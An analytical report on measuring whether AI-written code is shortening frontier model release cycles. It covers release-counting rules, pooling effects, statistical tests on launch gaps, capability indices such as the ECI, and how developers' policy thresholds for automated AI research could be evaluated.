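# Measuring whether AI-assisted engineering shortens frontier model release cycles

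## What has to be measured, and the steps between a coding tool and a new model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what existing systems can do. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models and keep replacing them with better ones. The release cycle is the work and time it takes a developer to get from one frontier model to the next, from research to public launch. Outsiders see little of that work, but they can measure the release interval, which is the number of days between two public launches.

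Since 2025 these companies have handed much of their programming to their own models. At Anthropic, staff describe a task to Claude, the company's model, which then writes and runs the code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. New models also arrive more often. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets its safety thresholds, that it could deploy better models "more often than ever".

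Models may be coming out faster because AI writes the code, but several steps lie between faster programming and an earlier launch, and the gain can shrink at each one.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

The cycle starts with research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides research into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and putting datasets together, so engineers' time is the limit, and coding tools help most directly here. Running a large experiment occupies many machines for as long as the calculation takes, so a company whose chips are all in use gains little from having the next experiment ready a week early. Ranking ideas takes judgement and is still mostly human work. Anthropic reports that Claude can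 match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while large gaps remain in choosing what to work on.

In pretraining, the next stage, the developer trains a very large neural network on an enormous body of text and other data. This can take months, and its speed depends mainly on computing power. Extra engineers do not make the chips run faster, although better code can get more out of each chip. People also have to watch the run for failures and step in, as Chan and colleagues point out, so even this stage takes some engineering time. In post-training, the developer then trains the raw model further until it behaves as a useful assistant, which takes both computing power and a good deal of human work on data, tasks and grading.

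Safety testing and launch come last, and how long they take depends much less on coding speed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows these stages unusually clearly. Early signs during training pointed to very strong capabilities, so Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before making an early version widely available to staff on February 24, 2026. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model. Anthropic published the system card on April 7, 42 days after the internal release, and announced in it that only a small number of partners would get access, for defensive cybersecurity. An outsider counting general launches would therefore not have counted this model. Faster coding could have shortened only part of those six weeks, because testers need time with a model and executives have to decide how to respond to the results.

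Launch decisions have affected release timing more since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the stronger safeguards the company needed for Astra, its first model to reach the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A long release interval after such a decision would not show how fast the company's engineers work.

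The stages also overlap. While one model is in testing, other teams are usually preparing the next. Time saved on a task brings the launch forward only if that task was holding it up.

### The chain from tool to launch

Six quantities link a coding tool to a model's launch date. People often quote one as if it were another, so each needs a clear definition.

1. Adoption share: the fraction of people, code or work in which staff use AI tools.
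2. Task speedup: how many times faster staff finish a given task with AI than without it.
3. Researcher uplift: how many times faster staff would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it.
4. Research speedup: the factor by which progress in algorithms and training methods gets faster, given both the staff and the computing power available for experiments.
5. Overall progress speedup: the factor by which model capability rises faster, counting research and larger training runs together.
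6. Release interval: the number of days between public launches.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, relates the speedup of one part of a process to the time the whole process takes. If a part that takes up a fraction p of the original time becomes s times faster, the process takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time. Suppose coding is 30% of a release cycle and becomes ten times faster. Coding then takes 3% of the original cycle time and the other 70% is unchanged, so the new cycle takes 73% as long as the old one, a saving of 27%. If coding became instantaneous, the saving would be 30%.

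| Coding's share of the cycle | Coding 2× faster | Coding 10× faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% shorter | 27% shorter | 30% shorter |
| 50% | 25% shorter | 45% shorter | 50% shorter |
| 70% | 35% shorter | 63% shorter | 70% shorter |

Once the speedup is large, the share matters more. Going from tenfold to infinitely fast coding adds at most a few points to the saving in each row, while moving from the top row to the bottom one more than doubles it. Yet companies and toolmakers tend to advertise task speedup.

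The arithmetic assumes that the stages follow one another, that the amount of work stays fixed, and that speeding up one stage doesn't affect the others. Real laboratories break all of these assumptions. Anthropic found that as its staff produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck, so part of the time saved writing code was spent checking it. The amount of work changes too. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so although the task speedup was huge and the fixes were presumably worth having, they may have barely shortened the release cycle.

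The simple calculation can also understate the benefit. Researchers who save time on coding can run more or better experiments and finish on the same date with a stronger model.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has estimated the effect of the middle steps between a coding tool and a new model. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts from a survey in which the median Anthropic respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and takes that figure at face value as a researcher uplift. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, which does not quadruple because staff work faster. Redwood therefore raises the uplift to the power 0.55, which gives a research speedup of about 2.15. Redwood estimates that only about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The rest comes from larger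 training runs, which this calculation leaves unchanged, so the overall speedup is roughly 1.75 (two thirds of 2.15 plus one third).

These constants are guesses, as Redwood Research acknowledges. It considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those the same fourfold uplift would yield about 1.3 or 2.1. The fourfold figure is also doubtful. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower than the survey answers, and says that the eightfold rise since 2024 in code merged per engineer per day almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood put the real uplift at about 1.55, with low confidence, which under its formula makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. So a company could truthfully report that AI writes most of its code and that engineers merge eight times as much of it, while its models improve only a fifth faster than they would without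 AI.

The last step is the developer's decision about when to release a model. If a developer releases a new model whenever it has improved by a fixed amount, making progress 1.75 times as fast would shorten the intervals between releases by 43%. A developer that releases every six months regardless would see larger improvements between models but no change in the intervals.

### Three questions that need separate answers

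There are three separate questions: whether releases have become more frequent, whether capability is rising faster, and whether AI-assisted engineering is the cause. Evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about another.

A developer can release models more often without improving them any faster. If it used to ship one large upgrade a year and now ships the same improvement in three instalments, its release rate has tripled but its rate of progress hasn't changed. Changes in training method can also make releases more frequent. In 2025, OpenAI attributed its more frequent deployments to advances in reasoning models, which could unlock new capabilities with less training than the previous approach needed. Its explanation did not mention AI-written code.

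Capability can also rise faster for reasons that have little to do with AI tools, such as more chips, more staff or a good idea. Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors by more than expected from the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the extra gain to factors other than AI-accelerated research. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

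If research is getting harder, progress might have slowed without AI tools, so even a steady trend could hide a large contribution from them. A graph of past progress cannot settle this alone, because measuring that contribution requires a comparison with what the same company would have achieved without the tools, which nobody can observe.

Launch dates are enough to measure how often models are released. Measuring how fast capabilities improve requires a scale on which the same difference in score represents the same improvement for old models as for new ones. Showing that AI-assisted engineering sped up either one requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

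### Who needs the answer

Investors and customers want to know when the next model will come, but the question is more pressing for safety policy. If AI tools speed up the research that produces better AI tools, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Chan and colleagues note that companies must judge whether human review is keeping pace with AI-generated work, and that policymakers must decide what to require companies to report and how to fit regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation. Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

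Two developers have written the pace of AI progress into their own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for automated research and development that Anthropic can meet in either of two ways. The first is a model able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic can "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It must also be plausible that the automation of research or engineering, rather than headcount, computing power or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, such that a continuing trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. The wording is from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and which Anthropic (2026) still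 listed as current on December 2.

Doubling here means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean roughly an 81-fold gain in a year, because the gains from two normal years multiply (9 × 9) rather than add. Making researchers twice as productive is not enough. Readers had found the earlier wording open to that interpretation, and Anthropic (2026) ruled it out in an April 2 update. On Redwood's constants, doubling overall progress takes a researcher uplift of about 5.3.

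To apply the test, an evaluator has to measure aggregate capability on a scale where rates of progress are comparable across years. The evaluator also needs two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. The evaluator then has to judge the cause, but only to a standard of plausibility. Because expecting a doubling is enough, the evaluator may have to assess forecasts as well as records. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 on the basis of expected future models. One reason to allow forecasts is that by the time a benchmark trend bends upward, the research behind it is already over.

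The OpenAI framework, dated April 2025, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, one of which can be met by a speedup in model development. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. This threshold concerns researcher uplift, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still includes evaluations for it. The upper threshold, Critical, calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. A model would reach it by being a superhuman research agent, or by causing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took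 about twenty weeks in 2024.

This is the closest either company comes to a rule about release cycles, and its threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. With Redwood's constants, fivefold overall progress would require a researcher uplift of around 34, beyond the range in which Redwood trusts its formula. An evaluator would need the start and end dates of each generation inside the company, a way to show that two improvements are equivalent, and evidence that the model caused the change. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI hasn't defined "generational improvement" or "several months" and has no measure of equivalence across releases. It also objects that the condition would be met too late, because if "several months" means six, the company would already have made roughly three years' worth of progress at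 the old pace.

The post would replace it with a simpler trigger. An independent body would call a halt once a model reached a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person two months. That would be easier to check, but it would measure what a model can do rather than how quickly the developer got there.

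## Timing the releases: what to count and how many are needed

Any claim that a developer has sped up depends on a list of launch dates, and existing lists differ in how many launches they count. For the first quarter of 2026, the tracking site LLM Stats counted 255 frontier-class releases, according to the newsletter AI Sustained (2026), while the company blog Digital Applied (2026) counted about 12. The research group Epoch AI keeps a dated list of models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The list includes 17 models released that quarter, and only two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored higher than every earlier model.

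Each of these numbers could be right under its own counting rule. To tell whether releases have sped up, an analyst has to pick a rule that fits the question and apply it to the whole period.

### What counts as a release

Some trackers include a very broad range of changes. Evertune's *AI Model Release Tracker* (2026) has an entry for two new options in Google's AI search summaries, a save button and a button for plainer language. DemandSphere (2026) is stricter, leaving out image generators and holding back any launch it can't confirm beyond a single timeline. But it adopted the rule on image generators only on September 30, 2026, and a change of scope partway through a record looks like a change in the pace of releases unless someone also revises the older entries.

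Variants are harder to count because developers now sell each generation in several sizes and update them at different times. The main launches reported after August 13, 2026, when Epoch AI's list ends, show this problem.

| 2026 | Developer | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| By September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 22 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
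| September 28 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| September 29 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November 17 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Week of November 16 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Week of November 30 | Google | Gemini 4 Live, a voice model |

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) covered GPT-6 Astra, and Last Week in AI (2026) covered the other September launches, which it described as mid-tier and cost-reduced models. Most of the later entries come from a Japanese weekly newsletter, FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). On a chart by Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest ECI score of any public model in November, at 174.

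OpenAI had five launch dates in the 131 days from July 9, when it launched GPT-5.6, to November 17, with an average of 33 days between launches. Counting only the top model of each generation leaves three dates (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) and an average of 66 days. The launch dates of the cheaper models are weaker evidence of how long OpenAI needs to push the frontier forward, although some customers care more about those models than about the flagship.

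Version numbers are a poor guide to what counts as a new model, since marketing departments choose them. The LessWrong post *visual reference for frontier large language models* uses developers' descriptions to distinguish new models from updates. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out point releases "to avoid rewarding version-number inflation", but it counts GPT-5.5, and its Claude series runs up to Opus 4.8. It's unclear what rule includes those and excludes other point releases. One alternative is to count a launch only if the model outperforms everything its developer has released before. That removes marketing from the decision, but the count then depends on a capability scale and is affected by any errors in the scores.

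Even a model that analysts agree to count can have several release dates. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, and opened it to the public on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Claude Fable 5 launched on June 9, and the government had it pulled three days later, according to Pritchard (2026) in *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch*. Fable 5 later came back, so an analyst could date it from its first launch or its return, and should record both.

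Lists also give different dates for ordinary launches. *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (alckasoc, 2026) dates MiniMax M2.7 to April 12, when its weights became downloadable, while Epoch AI gives March 18. For xAI's Grok 4.3, the dates are April 30 and, for a beta version, April 17. Epoch AI's entry for "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" has a release date in January 2024. Errors of two or three weeks matter a good deal when a developer's launches are one month apart, though they hardly mattered when launches were four months apart.

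### What the existing counts show

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers between March 14, 2023 and July 16, 2026, leaving out image and video models and treating a family launched on one day as one release. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, used a broader list of 223 language models from ten developers, going back to 2018. The investment firm ARK has published medians instead of averages.

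| Days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Part of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto, average, seven developers pooled | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| ARK, median | 37.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Keenable, average, ten developers pooled | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Segreto, average, Anthropic alone | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Segreto, average, OpenAI alone | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| New top score on Epoch AI's list, average | – | 61 | 52 | 56 |

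The bottom row, calculated for this report, is the number of days in each period divided by the number of models that beat every earlier one. The 2026 figure for Keenable is similarly calculated as 212 days divided by 55 releases.

ARK's median gap between releases rose in 2025, while Segreto's average gap halved. Different lists may explain part of that, but the two statistics also differ. The average depends only on the number of releases and the dates of the first and last, while the median depends on how the launches cluster. Four gaps of 30 days have the same average as gaps of 5, 5, 5 and 105 days, but the median drops from 30 to 5. The median can therefore fall in a year when developers release no more models than before, because they respond to one another's launches. The average is the safer measure of pace, ideally with the individual gaps listed beside it.

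Counting rules also change the measured release rate for a single company. SwiftAlerts counted 13 major Anthropic releases from the start of 2023 to June 2026, 11 from OpenAI, 8 from Google, 7 from Meta and 5 from DeepSeek. Its annual rates for the last four quarters of that period were 6, 5, 4, 0 and 2, in the same order. Segreto's 29-day gap for Anthropic would mean 12 or 13 releases a year, about twice the SwiftAlerts figure, and Keenable's list has 27 Anthropic releases in all. Meta's zero looks like an omission, because Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, dated April 8, 2026, with a score close to that of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Both SwiftAlerts and Segreto wrote that Meta had shipped no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025.

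Not every count shows an acceleration. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) found about 20 new models a month from the major developers in the catalogue of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with no upward trend between November 2025 and August 2026. Large frontier gains, of at least three points on the firm's index, came about three and a half months apart. A flat rate over nine months is still compatible with a rise over three years.

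The gap between benchmark leaders is harder to interpret. A leader is a model that takes the top score outright, so this measure excludes cheap variants and other models that don't set a record. Keenable averaged the five most recent gaps between leaders on one index and got 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 in July 2026. The same average on Epoch AI's list is 58, 48 and 41 days, so most of the fall and all of the rebound disappear when the index changes. There are so few leaders that a five-gap average depends heavily on which models happened to beat the record by a fraction of a point. On Epoch AI's scores, the industry set six new public records in 2024, seven in 2025 and four in the first seven and a half months of 2026, which is close to a constant rate. How much each record raised the score is a separate question that belongs to the measurement of capability.

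### Pooling developers makes the industry look faster

Suppose five developers each release a model every 150 days, on unrelated dates. Together they release one every 30 days on average. If five more developers join at the same pace, the average gap between releases falls to 15 days. A chart of this pooled gap would show releases coming twice as fast, although each company is working no faster than before. The pooled rate is the sum of the individual rates, so it rises whenever a developer enters the market.

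For example, alckasoc lists eight flagships from eight developers between April 12 and April 30, 2026, an average gap of 2.6 days, but no developer was building a model that quickly. By Epoch AI's dates, 49 days passed between OpenAI's previous full-size GPT and GPT-5.5, 70 days between Anthropic's previous Opus and Opus 4.7, and 144 days between DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4-Pro.

Segreto is aware of this and calls the industry trend "largely a composition effect", which is probably too strong for the period since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had gaps of 116 and 103 days between releases in 2024, so together they made about seven releases that year, a little over half of the twelve Segreto counts. In early 2026 their gaps were 29 and 35 days, a combined rate of about 23 releases a year, or roughly half of the industry's pace. So about half of the increase came from two companies already in the market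 releasing more often. The other five developers account for the rest, partly by entering the market and partly by speeding up.

Segreto also doubts that the trend can continue, because part of the last halving came from a switch to smaller, more frequent upgrades, and a company can make that switch only once. Extending the curve to daily releases by 2029 assumes that some other change will speed up releases.

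A version of the pooling error can occur inside one company. A developer with a six-month release cycle and three models in progress at staggered stages can launch one every two months. Adding a fourth team would cut the interval to six weeks without shortening any model's cycle. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody takes a frontier model from research to launch in 12 days, so the two must have been in development at the same time. To find out whether the cycle has shortened, an analyst would need to know when work on each model began, and developers rarely publish that.

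### How many releases it takes to be sure

Looking at one developer at a time avoids the first kind of pooling but leaves very few releases. The calculations below are original and treat a developer's launches as random events with a steady underlying rate, the usual starting point for counts.

SwiftAlerts reports that Anthropic's annual rate roughly tripled, to 6. Suppose a developer made two releases in one year and six in a later one. If its underlying rate had stayed the same, each of the eight releases would have been equally likely to fall in either year, like eight tosses of a coin. Of the 256 possible sequences, 28 put exactly six releases in the later year, 8 put seven there, and one puts all eight there. A rise at least this large would therefore occur by chance in 37 of 256 cases, or about 14% of the time. Allowing for an equally large fall as well raises the figure to about 29%.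 Researchers conventionally want less than 5%, so a rise from two releases to six is far from enough to show that the underlying rate changed.

The same reasoning shows how many releases would be enough. If the rate in the later period is r times the earlier rate, and the periods are equally long, each release has a probability p = r/(1 + r) of falling in the later one. The total number of releases needed is about

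n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the test would detect a real change of that size four times out of five.

| True change in the release rate | Releases needed over two equal periods |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 29 |
| 2 times | 68 |
| 1.75 times | 103 |
| 1.5 times | 194 |
| 1.2 times | about 950 |

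Detecting a doubling therefore takes about 68 releases, and SwiftAlerts lists only 13 for Anthropic since 2023. With that many, this test would detect a true doubling about one time in seven. The bottom row matches Redwood Research's lower estimate of the overall speedup. Even if that speedup translated directly into launches, no developer will release enough models for it to be detectable in the dates.

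Companies plan their launches and seldom release two flagships in a week and then none for a year. The gaps between launches are therefore more regular than they would be at random, which reduces the number of releases needed to detect a change. If the standard deviation of a developer's gaps is half their average, the number needed to detect a doubling falls to about a quarter, or 17. The lengths and order of the gaps also contain information that is lost when comparing only two yearly totals.

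Epoch AI's dates allow a test of that kind. Starting with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the gaps between Anthropic models that scored higher than every earlier public Anthropic model were 112, 124, 125, 87, 75, 55, 56, 73, 70, 42 and 12 days. The Mann-Kendall test for trends compares each gap with every later one. The later gap is shorter in 47 of the 55 pairs, while a random order would give 27 or 28 on average. A result this lopsided would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. For OpenAI, the same rule starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives 13 gaps, and the later gap is shorter in 49 of the 78 pairs. A result that lopsided would arise by chance about one time in four.

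There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's successive best models came closer together up to the middle of 2026, and no clear evidence of this for OpenAI. I would not rely too heavily on the Anthropic result, because the test can't distinguish a shorter cycle from more models being developed in parallel. Also, by the end of the list on August 13, Anthropic had gone 65 days without beating Fable 5, and leaving out that unfinished gap makes its recent pace look faster than it was. Claude Opus 5, launched on July 24, missed the record by less than a point, well within the margin of error, and one more point would have ended the gap at 45 days.

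Analysts can get more data by combining results from several developers, as long as they first compare each developer with its own earlier releases. New entrants add nothing until they have earlier releases to compare with. The developers' release timings also aren't independent, because they buy similar chips and watch one another's launches.

### Public dates and internal dates

Everything so far uses public launch dates. The internal availability date, the day most of a developer's staff could first use a model, is usually more useful for measuring the effect of coding tools. It comes before most of the launch decisions, and from that day the model can start helping to build its successor.

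The gap between two public launches equals the gap between the dates the two models reached staff, plus any change in the delay between internal use and launch. If new models reach staff every 60 days and the delay is always 20 days, the public also gets a model every 60 days. If the delay rises to 50 days for the next model, the public waits 90 days, although the engineers have not slowed down. Such changes matter less over a long record, because only the first and last delays affect the average gap. Thirty extra days of delay add two and a half days to the average over twelve intervals, but 10 to 15 days over two or three, which can reverse the conclusion.

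A model that never reaches the public distorts the timing more, because two internal gaps merge into one public gap. Mythos Preview, which reached Anthropic's staff on February 24, 2026, is missing from the public sequence, which goes from Opus 4.6 on February 5 to Opus 4.7 on April 16, a gap of 70 days with only the smaller Sonnet 4.6 in between. Opus 4.7 was also not Anthropic's best model when it launched. A comment on the LessWrong post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes a passage explaining that Opus 4.7 "does not advance the capability frontier", because Mythos Preview, released earlier, scores higher on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Anyone timing the frontier from general launches would therefore replace Mythos Preview with a weaker model that launched seven weeks after Mythos Preview reached staff.

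Outsiders can sometimes establish a minimum delay between a model becoming usable and its deployment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on September 1 that Anthropic had given it ten business days of pre-deployment access to Claude Mythos 5.1, so the model must have been usable at least two weeks before its deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on December 5 that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography in recent months, which shows that the models existed but not for how long. According to FORSMILE's issue of December 6, OpenAI has written that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September. A count of launches leaves out models that a company stopped working on before release.

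A proper internal record requires access to a developer's data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, working with internal data on both released and unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the resulting report, is the best source of its kind, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The unreleased models matter because, as Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but the internal ones rule out that explanation.

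An internal list needs its own counting rules because a developer saves many intermediate versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and could present any of them as a separate model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the unreleased models in METR's graph share dates with public ones, and took them to be different checkpoints of the same underlying models. They differ from their public counterparts by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate that METR estimated. If dprkay is right, counting them separately would add two releases to the record that don't reflect new release cycles. Counting only models that most staff could use would exclude checkpoints that only a few researchers ran.

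Customers and regulators planning for the next launch still need the public dates, however long a gap Anthropic's current pause leaves in them.

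## Measuring capability gained per month instead of launches

Between February 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic launched three public models that each beat all its earlier ones, or one about every 120 days. From then until June 2026, it launched eight, or one about every 59 days. But its best ECI score, as measured by Epoch AI, rose at nearly the same speed in both periods. It gained 15.3 points in 361 days (15.5 a year) in the first and 20.7 points in 470 days (16.1 a year) in the second, because the average gain per launch fell from 5.1 points to 2.6.

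Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the true rates may differ more than that. Even so, anyone counting launches would have concluded that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

A better measure is how long developers took to achieve an improvement of a fixed size. This fixed-gain interval stays the same when a company splits one upgrade into three smaller ones. But it depends on a scale that is consistent across old and new models, so the first step is to establish what an ECI point means.

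### What a point on the ECI means

No single benchmark covers the whole period since 2023, because current models get almost everything right on tests from GPT-4's time, and newer tests are hard enough that GPT-4 would fail almost all of their questions. The ECI covers the period by linking tests through the models that took several of them. It builds on the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and uses a form of item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who took different versions of an exam.

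The calculation gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50% on it. The slope (a) sets how quickly scores rise as models get better. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI's standard index excludes models with fewer than four benchmark results.

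Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 150, a harder one has a difficulty of 170, and both have a slope of 0.2. The slope is invented for the example.

| Model's capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 150 | 50% | 2% |
| 158 | 83% | 8% |

Each 8-point step on the ECI multiplies the odds of success by about five on both benchmarks, even though scores on the harder one barely rise between the first two models. Equal ECI gains are equal in this sense, but they needn't be equally useful to customers or equally hard for researchers to achieve.

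Epoch AI scales the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, which came out in June 2024 and August 2025. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so percentage differences between ECI scores are meaningless.

Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in the September 2026 data and 152 on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, which comes from a later edition. That two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress at recent rates, so the scores at both ends of any interval should come from the same edition.

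### The time to gain eight points

GPT-5.5 scores about eight points higher than GPT-5, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before the spring of 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. An eight-point gain takes 12 months at the earlier rate and 6.4 months at the later one.

An analyst can also calculate the interval directly from launch dates, by noting when a public model first reached each level. The dates below are based on the September 2026 scores.

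| Level | First public model to reach it | Date | Months since the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | – |
| 134 | o1-mini | September 2024 | 18.0 |
| 142 | o1 | December 2024 | 3.2 |
| 150 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 7.7 |
| 158 | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 6.9 |

The count of new records did not reflect any of this, because it stayed nearly constant from 2024 to the middle of 2026. In 2024, o1-mini and o1 set two of the six records but accounted for 12.7 of the year's 16.5 points.

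The interval in each row depends on which levels are chosen. With levels two points higher (128, 136 and so on), the last three intervals become 6.6, 7.6 and 5.1 months, which looks like a recent speedup that the table above doesn't show. A line fitted to all the records is steadier, and Epoch AI's studies use fitted lines.

### Has capability growth sped up?

The most careful public test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four measures of capability:

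- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, timed on skilled people, that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted them to only the early data, checked their predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This guards against the common mistake of choosing a curve because it fits past data best, since a more flexible curve always fits that data at least as well but often predicts worse.

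Release frequency could still have distorted the answer. If a developer's ability rises by one point a month and it launches a model every six months, its best public model is on average three points behind what it could offer. Switching to monthly launches cuts the average lag to half a point. The public record then climbs an extra 2.5 points during the switch, although the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed.

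Epoch AI therefore prepared four versions of the data. The first included only models that set a record, and the second included only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third was a daily series that carried the best score forward until the next record. The fourth connected each record to the next with a straight line, which removes the effect just described because steady progress produces the same line regardless of the number of launches. The main conclusions held in all four versions, so more frequent launches did not create the acceleration.

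On three of the measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI introduced the first ones in September 2024. They started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study can't determine an exact growth rate.

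WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. This may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. There may also be too little data to detect an acceleration, since the record includes only about a year of models from before the reasoning era.

I think the WeirdML result deserves more weight than a three-to-one count would give it. The other three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers have trained models directly on such tasks on a large scale, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less, or not at all.

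### Time horizons

One doubling of the time horizon is a natural fixed gain for METR's measure. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November 2025. Based on only those three points, the horizon doubled about every 267 days between GPT-4 and o1-preview, and about every 118 days between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5.

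That comparison is stronger than the data can support. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours, and that uncertainty alone would put the second doubling time anywhere from 76 to 191 days. Ranges this wide are hard to avoid when few test tasks are as long, in human working time, as those the best models can now complete. Epoch AI found a smaller change in horizon data going back to GPT-2, with horizons rising 40% faster from October 2024.

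### The 2024 break came before coding agents

In the same analysis, Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast the ECI was rising. The analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a single date, and the fit was best with that date at April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

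| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 8, 2024 | March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 |

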